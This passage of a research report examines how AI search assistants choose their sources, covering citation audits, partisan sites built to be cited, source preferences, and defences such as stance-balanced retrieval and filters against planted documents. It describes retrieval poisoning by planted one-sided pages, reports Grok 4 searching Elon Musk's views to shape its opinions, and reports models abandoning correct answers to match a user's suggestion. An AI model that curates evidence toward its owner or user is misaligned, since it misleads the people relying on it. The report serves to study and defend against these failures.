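The First Circuit's March 2017 decision in *Jones v. Gelb* is on PACER but not on Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law. Antonio Jones, a prisoner without a lawyer, alleged that an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in full restraints. The court revived his claim against the officer by relying on cases from other circuits, which McAlister argues may have made new law in the First Circuit. The court didn't reverse or send back any other state prisoner's appeal in the same twelve months. An agent that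 searched only the three commercial databases on behalf of a similar prisoner would miss a helpful ruling, and could also conclude that no state prisoner had won an appeal there that year.

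## When an agent searches for itself, who chooses its sources?

An agent that can search the open web can look beyond one publisher's database. It would probably still miss the ruling on Antonio Jones's appeal, because PACER charges for court documents and a search engine can't index pages it can't access. Open search splits the curator's job among several parties, and none of them sees the whole selection.

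Suppose the councillor asks a general assistant with web search about the driving charge. The company that runs the search engine has already decided which pages to keep in its index (its stored copy of the web) and how to rank them. The assistant's maker has chosen that search engine and may have set rules about which sites to use. Newspapers have decided whether AI companies' software may read their articles. The model then writes the queries and picks which results to open and which to cite. The councillor also has some influence through the wording of the question.

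### Concentration and political lean

Most audits cover only the links in the finished answers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from a website where people compared answers from two AI search systems between March and May 2025. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which pointed to news outlets. Yang placed each outlet on a scale from −1 to +1 according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its articles on Twitter, and counted those between −0.33 and +0.33 as centre.

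| Maker of the models | News citations that went to the 20 most-cited outlets | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then Google's three shares would add up to more than 102%.)

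Reuters alone received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations. In all three model families, most citations went to centrist outlets, and left-leaning outlets received far more citations than right-leaning ones. Which outlets count as centrist depends on the scale. Yang's scale includes CNN and the *New York Times*, which some other ratings place on the left.

These figures don't show whether the systems favour the left, because they don't cover the sources the systems could have cited. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) has a better baseline. It compares Google's AI summaries with its ordinary search results, using the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, from 243 countries. The summaries linked to fewer left-leaning sources, and to more that were centrist, right-leaning or rated low in credibility. The two audits are compatible, since a system can cite many more left-leaning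 than right-leaning outlets and still lean left less than ordinary search results do.

The audits do disagree about how concentrated the sources are. Aral and colleagues found that Google's summaries linked more often to the thousand most-visited websites, and less often to obscure ones, than ordinary search did. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly than the two traditional ones and favoured less popular sites. One likely reason is that Aral and colleagues studied a single Google feature, while the other audit covered products from several companies.

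Zhang, Ye and colleagues also found that 38% of the websites appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in AI answers, so about half the websites that the AI engines cited never appeared on the first page of Google or Bing. AI answers contained 4.3 links on average, compared with 10.3 in traditional search, and 82% of Grok's answers contained none. When an answer has no links, a reader can't check which sources the engine chose, or even tell whether it chose any.

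Users don't seem to push the makers of these systems towards any particular mix of sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the answer a person preferred and the political lean or quality of its news sources.

### The index and the company behind it

An assistant that relies on someone else's search engine inherits some of that engine's choices. Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared how evenly citations were spread over websites. ChatGPT's differed significantly from Google's but not from Bing's, and they suggest this is because ChatGPT relied on Bing. Damião, Almeida and colleagues report more direct evidence in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026). Before the 2024 American election, they sent automated users to search engines and chatbots with neutral questions, such as which issues mattered most.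 The mix of issues in answers from Microsoft's Copilot closely resembled the mix in results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

Their European results were different. Before that year's European Parliament election, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, and so did ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test. The group does not report the same pattern for Copilot. So an index can pass on its slant but doesn't always, and a model can have a similar slant without any index. The chatbot samples were small: 128 answers for Europe and 77 for the United States.

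Some companies own the assistant, the index and many of the websites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten assistants in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. For three Chinese assistants, they compared how often each cited its parent company's websites with how often the other assistants cited the same websites.

| Assistant | Parent company | Share of its citations that went to the parent's sites | Ratio to the other assistants' share | Implied share on the other assistants |
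|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 | 1.8% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 | 1.9% |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 | 2.3% |

(The last column is a new calculation, the share divided by the ratio.)

A company might rank its own sites higher, but the ratio also rises if rival assistants cite those sites less because they cannot read them or have poor copies. Baijiahao, a Baidu publishing platform, supplied a fifth of Wenxin's citations and appeared in no other assistant's. Liu and colleagues could observe only the citations, so they can't tell whether a company favours its own sites or its rivals lack access to them. Either way, a quarter of the evidence the user gets comes from the company that made the assistant.

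The ten assistants also differed in which websites they cited most. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of websites on both, divided by the number on at least one. For the assistants' twenty most-cited sites, the average overlap was 0.201, so a typical pair shared about seven sites (seven in common would score 7/33, or 0.21).

A company also decides whether its AI answers a question. Google's AI summaries appeared for 1% of Aral and colleagues' COVID-19 queries in 2024 and for 66% of the same queries in 2025. Summaries became more common on every topic, but far less sharply on the others. Only half of the COVID-19 summaries cited sources, compared with 92% of the others. Aral and colleagues connect the change to a January 2025 executive order in which President Trump ended federal efforts against online misinformation. The timing fits, but they give no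 other evidence for that motive. Their claim that companies rarely announce such decisions is better supported, and it means outsiders learn of them only by repeating the same searches.

### Publishers that keep agents out

DiResta (2026) discusses this secrecy in *Invisible Source Skew*, an essay written with Kate Klonick. They argue that public debate has focused on what people add to the information supply, such as foreign propaganda and AI-written junk, and much less on which information AI systems retrieve, which sources they can reach, and which data only certain companies can get. The pages a model looks up are separate from its training text, and paywalls and restrictions on crawlers (programs that collect web pages) can make the two differ.

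A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file on its website, or it can put its articles behind a paywall. Publishers that depend on subscriptions have good reason to do so, while campaign groups usually want as many readers as possible, human or not. Suppose the web holds ten newspaper articles and ten campaign pages about the driving charge, and eight of the newspaper articles are closed to an assistant. Campaign pages make up half of the twenty pages but ten of the twelve (83%) that the assistant can read. Nobody chose this mix, and even a neutral search engine would return it.

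Publishers can also sell access. By March 2025, OpenAI had announced agreements with the publishers of at least eight of the ten news outlets that its models cited most in Yang's data, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *Axios*, *Time* and *Le Monde*. Yang's figures for those eight add up to 37% of the OpenAI models' news citations. The agreements may have made these outlets easier to reach or ranked them higher. But large outlets are also more likely to get agreements, and Yang stresses that an outside audit can't separate the causes.

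The same difference in access might affect political advice. When Sho Miyazaki and Dan Thompson published research on AI's role in Japanese politics, commentators discussed how AI might reward partisan content. Access could plausibly explain such an effect, since a party's own site is free to read and much good journalism isn't. Many partisan links in the answers would not confirm this, because the model or the search engine might favour those pages for their wording. Researchers would need to ask the same questions with and without the paywalled articles supplied. If the advice shifted, access would be at least part of the cause.

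### Publishers that want to get in

Other publishers write for chatbots deliberately. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested seven chatbots on questions related to twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Its analysts published the results in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer described a site as partisan.

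The percentages are based on 24 answers per chatbot. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its answers, Claude in 12 and Grok in 7. With so few answers, the gap between ChatGPT and Claude could easily be chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Grok probably isn't. Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. NewsGuard points out that the progressive networks had published much more during that period, so the difference may reflect how much material was available and not a political preference in the chatbots. The questions were also about topics these sites cover, and an ordinary election question would probably lead to them less often.

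A single person can have a similar influence. Ben Torres Ezrick controls the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website about the 2026 midterm elections. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by the *Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

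*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a National Public Radio report, found that when ChatGPT was asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each devoted to one Democratic candidate in a competitive House race. Huo found that Google's products mostly avoided promoting the sites, so an assistant's maker can evidently influence which sources it promotes. DiResta told Huo that campaigns and their opponents are now in a "competition for curation".

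Small elections are especially vulnerable because there is little else to retrieve. If only four independent articles mention a candidate, a new site with 16 pages can fill most of the agent's context without displacing any of them. Publishing on the sites that assistants already cite is also often easy. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited websites, and 15 of the platforms had low or medium barriers to both.

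Chatbots also cite state-controlled media. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes an audit in which four chatbots cited outlets such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT in 35% of answers on foreign policy. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. By NPR's measure, the chatbots also repeated false claims less often than the first page of search results did. Some of these citations are appropriate, because an answer about the Chinese government's position may need to quote that government.

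An auditor can also become a curator. The Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is launching a chatbot that answers only from sources the company rates as reliable. This should keep out the Kalamazoo Beacon, but it also means that one company's ratings determine what the chatbot's users can learn from it.

### Five models and 35 Senate races

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded what five models searched for and found, as well as the sources they cited. On each of the 18 days before the November 2026 midterms, they asked every model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, five per model, race and day.

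The models first differed in their search queries. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls and mostly looked up positions. Grok searched for candidates, issues and voting procedures. Each model's queries reflected a choice about what a voter needs to know, made before a search engine returned any pages.

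The citations differed just as much. About a quarter of GPT's went to government websites, mainly state election offices, and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's went to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site. The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day.

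The low overlap means that a user who picks an assistant also picks a selection of sources, usually without knowing it. It does not show which party causes the differences, since each model used its maker's own search tools. The queries are the clearest evidence of the model's influence, because the model writes them. Their effect also resembles agenda-setting by newspapers, in that a voter who reads an answer built from polls learns who is ahead, while one who reads an answer built from campaign sites learns what the candidates promise.

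### Preferences held in the weights

Two models given identical search results may use different ones because of who published them. This tendency to favour some sources regardless of content is called source preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models on 3,855 news events. For each event, a model had to choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and when the researchers swapped the names, the choices followed the names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when the articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

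Telling the models not to be biased barely helped and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The larger models had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another. These preferences may explain part of the lean Yang measured, but Yang's data can't separate their effect from that of the index.

Khan and colleagues also recorded reasonable uses of reputation. When models recommended readings, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons if the paper was about health, and in 19% if it was about computer vision. The journal's name is good evidence for a health paper but irrelevant to one on computer vision. Models were worse at recognising a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time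 under its account name on X.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, ran the test on real searches. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers, choosing from up to ten results at a time. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that each result appeared in every position.

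They gave each website s a rating β, with zero for the average website, and converted it into a preference score:

τ(s) = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

The score is the expected difference between how often a model picks a result from s and how often it picks an equally suitable one from an average website. The constant ν allows for ties, in which the model picks both or neither. If ν is 1 and β is 0.5, the score is 0.649/3.933, or about 0.17, so the model picks results from s about 17 percentage points more often.

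Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar American retailer. To find out whether these preferences leave users with worse results, Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where the model picked exactly one.

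| Source of the less suitable result | Source of the better result | How often the model picked the less suitable one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The preferences therefore do give the user worse results, though the estimate of how much worse depends on the judge, which saw only titles and short extracts and so could not take account of a shop's cheap returns or reliable delivery. In a stricter test, Song and colleagues kept the text of two equally suitable results fixed and swapped their sources. Models picked a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried a preferred shop's name than when it carried an avoided one's. The effect was 9 to 21 points for research papers. For accommodation it was smaller still in several models and not always distinguishable from zero.

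Training can create such a preference by accident. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose between products, always rewarding the choice that better met the request. In one version, a particular shop had the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally suitable, up from about half the time before. When the shop had the better product only 20% of the time in training, they picked it 24% to 29% of the time. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut, although the training never rewarded the name itself.

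Models seem to use the shortcut most when information is missing. When a request specified a price and the result did not show one, some models reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that a web address does not indicate price had almost no effect.

A model's preference for certain sources can limit a curator as well as help one. If the council's staff add an unknown group's report to the corpus next to a BBC article, the model may rely more on the BBC article. But these experiments measured which item a model picked, not what it concluded, so the effect on its answers to contested questions is still unmeasured.

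### Searching for one side

A user's opinion can determine what an agent finds. Xiao and Yu tested this in the same fictional worlds they used to study the order of search results. They asked a question either plainly or with a note in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The collection held equal amounts of evidence for both answers.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in how often it retrieved opposing evidence | Fall in how often it opened opposing evidence |
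|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three other Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable effect. The models that lost accuracy went wrong at different stages. The two GPT models often never found the evidence against the user's suggestion. Qwen usually found it but opened it less often. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it almost as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Models in the experiments on knowledge conflict similarly gave up correct answers for plausible ones.

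The result for the GPT models could also have come from the search tool, which matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't separate this effect from a deliberate search for support. A search engine that works by meaning might return a more balanced page for the same query. Whatever the cause, the councillor who writes "I've heard these charges kill shops, can you check?" would want the agent to search for more than charges and closed shops.

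A simpler task suggests that pleasing the user is not the only cause of this tendency. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), 11 models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted. A model that guesses "all odd numbers" learns little from trying more odd numbers if the real rule is broader. The models often proposed examples that fitted their own guess, and those that did this most were less likely to find the rule. Instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

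Similar advice had mixed effects on search. Xiao and Yu told the models to look for evidence against their leading answer. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, though it opened opposing evidence hardly more often than before. MiniMax opened it more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

The closest example of an agent using a single person as its source dates from July 2025. Days after xAI released Grok 4, the data scientist Jeremy Howard recorded a video in which he asked it for its view of the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Elon Musk's views, first on X, the social network that belongs to the same company, and then on the web. It consulted other sources only towards the end. Howard counted 64 citations, 54 of them about Musk.

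Grok could search the whole web and everyone's posts on X, but its own queries narrowed its sources to Musk, who had not put together a collection for this question. The programmer Simon Willison got a similar result when he asked which side Grok supported and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched Musk's account for posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel". Willison also checked xAI's instructions to the model and found that xAI had not told it to consult Musk, and had asked it to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question. He guessed that the model had inferred that it should consult Musk from knowing that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

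xAI's explanation, a few days later, was much the same. When a user asked what Grok thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that it was xAI's model, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions to say that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

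The behaviour did not appear in every test. One user who asked about the same conflict found that Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and chose Palestine. Willison got a different result when he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. The news site TechCrunch found that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked about immigration but not when asked about the best type of mango. These reports fit xAI's account that requests for the model's own opinion on a disputed subject triggered the behaviour. Each report describes single conversations, so the 54 citations show how extensive the behaviour could be, not how often it happened.

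Miyazaki and Thompson found that Grok relied most on the *New York Times* for news about the Senate races, but this is weak evidence that the problem has gone. They asked Grok for information that a voter could use, not for its opinion, and such a question would probably not have set off the behaviour in 2025 either.

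## What reduces the influence of a single curator?

xAI's remedy for Grok was a new instruction. Instructions are cheap to change, but the warning that Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 left about four-fifths of the curator's effect in place, because the model still read the same five documents. Other remedies change who chooses the documents, how the system picks from them, or what the answer discloses.

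### A second person to choose the documents

Medical researchers act as curators when they write a systematic review, which gathers the research on a question under stated rules. A database search may return thousands of records, and somebody has to read the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to examine in full. Most organisations that produce such reviews recommend that two people do this independently. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* estimates that using only one person cuts screening time by about 60%.

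Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, randomly assigned 280 people to screen 100 abstracts each, on either a drug or a public health topic, and checked their decisions against two published reviews. One person missed 13% of the relevant studies and a pair missed 3%. The pair also let through 31% of the irrelevant abstracts, against 21% for one person, which adds reading later but loses no evidence.

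Experienced reviewers miss fewer studies when they screen alone. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) combined four evaluations covering 23 screenings by nine people. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience.

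Missed studies do not always affect a review's conclusion. For seven of the screenings, researchers had recalculated the review's results without the missed studies. The findings hardly changed in four cases and changed substantially in three. The same person had done all three of those screenings, and in one had missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies. Waffenschmidt and colleagues conclude that a single experienced screener is acceptable for a quick review.

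Pairs do well because two people rarely overlook the same study. If an abstract stays in whenever either screener keeps it, and their mistakes are independent, a pair misses 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%, of the relevant studies, which is close to the measured 2.5%. A second screener helps with careless mistakes but not with shared opinions. If two council officers favour the driving charge and dismiss residents' letters as anecdotes, the letters stay out even if the officers work independently. The council would gain more from a second selector who opposes the charge, just as Wikipedia's articles gain from editors with opposing views.

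### Reviewers who chose different studies

Even systematic reviewers can disagree about what counts as evidence. *Why do we think we know what we know?* (Trinquart, Johns and Galea, 2016) examined ten systematic reviews of whether eating less salt reduces heart disease, strokes and deaths. Four concluded that it does, three concluded the opposite and three were inconclusive. Together they used 48 studies, but if one review had selected a study, the chance that another had also selected it was only 27%, and only 15% for randomised trials.

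| Conclusion of the review | Chance that it selected a study with the same conclusion | Chance that the other reviews selected such a study |
|---|---|---|
| Less salt is beneficial | 43.7% | 23.0% |
| The evidence contradicts this | 41.5% | 14.4% |
| Inconclusive | 89.7% | 5.3% |

The figures do not show that anyone chose studies to suit an opinion, because a review that happens to include more supportive studies will also tend to reach a supportive conclusion. The studies differed in design, population and outcome, so reviewers had good reasons to include some and not others. Even so, two agents that answered from different reviews' lists of studies would give different answers.

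Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues (2019), in *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices*, measured how much a result can change with reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to analyse them. They compared nalmefene and naltrexone, two drugs for alcohol problems. Of two earlier published reviews, one, funded by nalmefene's manufacturer, had favoured nalmefene, and the other, by Palpacuer's own team, had found no significant difference.

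No trial had compared the drugs directly, so the team used 9 placebo-controlled trials of nalmefene and 51 of naltrexone. They listed twelve choices that a reviewer must make, such as whether to include unpublished trials or trials shorter than twelve weeks. Ten of the choices had two options and two had three, and the team ran the analysis for all 2¹⁰ × 3² = 9,216 combinations.

Of the 9,216 results, 425 significantly favoured nalmefene, 616 significantly favoured naltrexone, and the other 89% showed no significant difference. A typical reviewer would therefore have found little difference between the drugs, but a reviewer who preferred either one could have picked a defensible-looking set of rules that favoured it.

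### Published rules and lists of exclusions

In the example of the twenty studies, five positive studies could justify a probability anywhere from 0.02 to 0.88, depending on how they reached the reader. A curator can make that clear by publishing the inclusion rule and a list of everything it excluded. If the residents' association had to list the twelve negative and three positive studies it left out, its readers could lower their estimate from 0.88 to 0.16. An agent could do the same if the list is in its context.

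In September 2025 President Trump linked paracetamol use in pregnancy to autism, relying on a review of 46 studies by Prada and colleagues. Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, found that the review had no protocol (a plan fixed in advance), no list of excluded studies and too little detail for anyone to repeat the search. Its senior author declared having been an expert witness in litigation over the drug, but the review did not explain how the team managed that conflict.

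*Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, a later review by D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), included 43 studies. According to HealthDay's *Systematic review shows acetaminophen in pregnancy does not increase risk for autism*, the review pooled 17 of them and found no link with autism in studies that compared siblings. Such studies matter because siblings share much of their genetic and family background.

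The largest study covered 2.48 million Swedish children. *Paracetamol in pregnancy: Navigating clinical uncertainty* reports that 1.42% of the children exposed to paracetamol in the womb had an autism diagnosis, against 1.33% of the others. But in a comparison between siblings, the risk ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no difference.

Prada and colleagues included the Swedish study but rated it as highly prone to bias, because only about 7.5% of its mothers had reported taking paracetamol, compared with about 50% in other research. Tunnicliffe and colleagues think some of Prada's concerns about sibling comparisons are valid, but that the review gave the contrary findings too little weight. An exclusion list would have shown whether other studies were missing, but it would not have settled how much the Swedish study should count, so curators also need to publish how they rated the documents they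 kept.

Clear rules also make it safer to rely on one curator. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that screeners miss more studies when the research question is vague. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports that letting one person reject abstracts on objective grounds, or for several reasons at once, retained 98% to 100% of the relevant studies. A rule such as "every published evaluation of a city-centre driving charge that measured traffic before and after" is easier for a curator to apply and for outsiders to check than "useful background".

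### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang and colleagues left the collection alone and changed how the system picks the five documents it passes to the model. Their rule works like this:

1. The search returns the 50 highest-ranked documents.
2. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 as for, against or neutral on the question.
3. The system takes the highest-ranked two for, two against and one neutral.
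4. If a category is short, the system goes down the ranking as far as document 50 to fill it.
5. If places are still empty, the highest-ranked remaining documents fill them, whatever their stance.

Suppose a search on the driving charge ranks supporting documents at 1, 2, 3 and 5, a neutral one at 4, and the first opposing ones at 9 and 14. An ordinary system gives the agent documents 1 to 5, none of which opposes the charge. Under the rule, the agent gets documents 1, 2, 4, 9 and 14.

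Yang and colleagues tested the rule alone, the warning alone, and both together. The table shows the gap, calculated for this report from their results, between the stance score with supporting documents added and the score with opposing documents added. A gap of zero would mean the added documents made no difference to the average stance.

| Average share of added documents | Neither | Warning only | Balancing only | Both |
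|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 0.531 | 0.382 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 18.9% | 0.698 | 0.547 | 0.115 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues measure each score's distance from zero. The warning alone cut that distance by 0.019 to 0.130, and balancing alone by 0.186 to 0.287. With both, the scores ended 0.005 to 0.034 from zero. With two added documents per topic, the smallest number tested, the improvement from using both could be due to chance. In the four models from other companies, using both reduced the average gap from 0.701 to 0.049.

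Balancing also helped when nobody had tampered with the collection. GPT-5.4 rated how well the answers covered the relevant arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.0 to 4.5 with both remedies. Two human raters checked 50 pairs of answers and also found better coverage, though the gains were smaller. The rule adds little time, since labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude Opus 4.8 needed to write an answer.

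The classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents in 30% of questions when the added documents were supporting, and in 23% when they were opposing. In a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled them as opposing because of their negative tone. The "balanced" set therefore contained four documents for the machines and none against. It included one more of the added documents than the set chosen without the balancing rule, and the answer stayed in favour. On average, such errors clearly worsened the scores only when the system used balancing alone on a collection with added opposing documents.

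The most serious limitation is that the rule can only choose among documents the curator admitted. Yang and colleagues started from an evenly divided collection, so the rule restored the collection's original balance. On over-the-counter birth control, the search found 11 documents in favour, 9 against and no neutral ones, even among the top 50. A third supporting document took the place meant for a neutral one, and the answer was in favour. If a collection had no opposing documents, the rule would fill all five places with supporting and neutral ones.

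A curator could also meet the quota with poor material. The rule picks by rank and stance, not quality, so two feeble objections to the driving charge would fill both opposing places just as two careful studies would. The answer might then look balanced even though its opposing half was weak.

### Different wording on the same side

Many search systems already try to avoid repetition, and their makers may assume that varied documents will cover both sides. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, picks documents one at a time and gives each remaining candidate the score

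λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already chosen

The constant λ sets how much weight relevance gets relative to novelty, and Yang and colleagues used 0.5. For example, the first document chosen might argue that the charge ruins shops. One candidate for the second argues that shops are fine, and its similarity to the first document is 0.9 because it discusses the same shops and sales figures. Another argues that the charge hurts commuters, and its similarity to the first is 0.5. If both are 0.8 similar to the question, the candidate defending the charge scores 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and the one about commuters scores 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the method picks a second document against the charge.

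This method left the answers leaning against the proposals when Yang and colleagues added opposing documents. When they added supporting documents, it did almost as well as the quota (+0.197 against the quota's +0.153), and the difference could be chance. Varied wording can therefore help, but the formula doesn't ensure that both sides appear.

### Filtering out planted documents

Wu and Saxena's filter removes suspect documents instead of setting a quota. Their method assumes that an outsider who plants one-sided passages writes them to match the question closely, so the passages will have both unusually high similarity to the question and an unusual stance. The filter sorts the candidates by similarity and tries every possible cut-off. For each, it compares the polarization scores of the passages below the cut-off with those of the passages above it, using a standard measure of how much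 two distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ L(y) × log(L(y) / R(y))

L(y) is the share of passages below the cut-off with polarization score y, and R(y) is the share of passages above it with that score. D is zero when both groups have the same mix of stances. The filter chooses the cut-off with the largest D, discards everything above it and passes on the five most similar passages from the rest.

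The filter reduced the shift in answers, compared with an unprotected system, by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3, 6.3 for the DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. The factors were 4.9 and 2.5 on two other sets of questions. For more than 70% of questions, the filter removed every planted passage from the five passages.

Wu and Saxena prove that the filter makes no errors if every planted passage is more similar to the question than every genuine one and there are enough candidate passages to measure the distributions exactly. Real collections meet neither condition. The error bound grows as the two groups overlap more in similarity. It shrinks only as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of candidates, so cutting it to a quarter takes 32 times as many. Their system had 20 candidates per question. The filter also discarded useful passages from a collection with no planted ones, which lowered the recall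 of relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56.

This filter defends the curator's choices and does not limit their influence. Wu and Saxena define bias as a shift away from the stance of the original collection and avoid defining a neutral position, so a collection that was one-sided from the start counts as unbiased. The filter could even protect its slant. If a second selector added a highly relevant report against the charge to a collection that favoured it, the report would combine high similarity with an unusual stance, which is the pattern the filter looks for.

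### Searching for the other side

An agent might instead search separately for arguments for and against the charge, but ordinary vector search would return much the same documents both times. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three embedding models instructions such as "Find statements rejecting", followed by a claim. With the strongest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding an off-the-shelf reranker reduced this only to 38.5%.

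Training the models on sets of three texts (a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument about the same claim on the other side) cut Qwen's rate of wrong-side results to 2%. But Qwen also began to return more arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic. In one test these rose from 5.6% to 12.9% of its results, because the model had learned to focus on words like "rejecting" at the expense of the subject. Training on a wider mix of wrong examples, including arguments that another model had rewritten to reverse their stance, partly corrected this problem in Qwen. The two weaker models could not handle topic and stance together.

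A retriever like this could find the opposing report at rank 80, which Yang and colleagues' rule never reaches, but it would still search only the curator's collection. An instruction to look for objections can't bring in anything the curator left out unless the agent also has access to a second collection or the web.

### Disclosure and declining to judge

Listing an answer's sources lets a reader check the documents the model used, but not how the curator chose the collection. A more informative note on the councillor's answer would read: "Council staff chose the twelve documents in this collection. Nine support the charge and three oppose it." The software can produce these counts with the kind of classifier Yang and colleagues used. Details matter because participants in López-Pérez and colleagues' experiment corrected for selection when they knew the exact rule, but hardly at all when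 they knew only that some draws were hidden.

An assistant can also decline to give a verdict when its evidence is thin or one-sided. The experiments on one-sided documents did not test this, because Yang and colleagues' prompt ruled out refusals. The political fact-checking tests allowed refusals, but models often gave a verdict even when the relevant article was missing.

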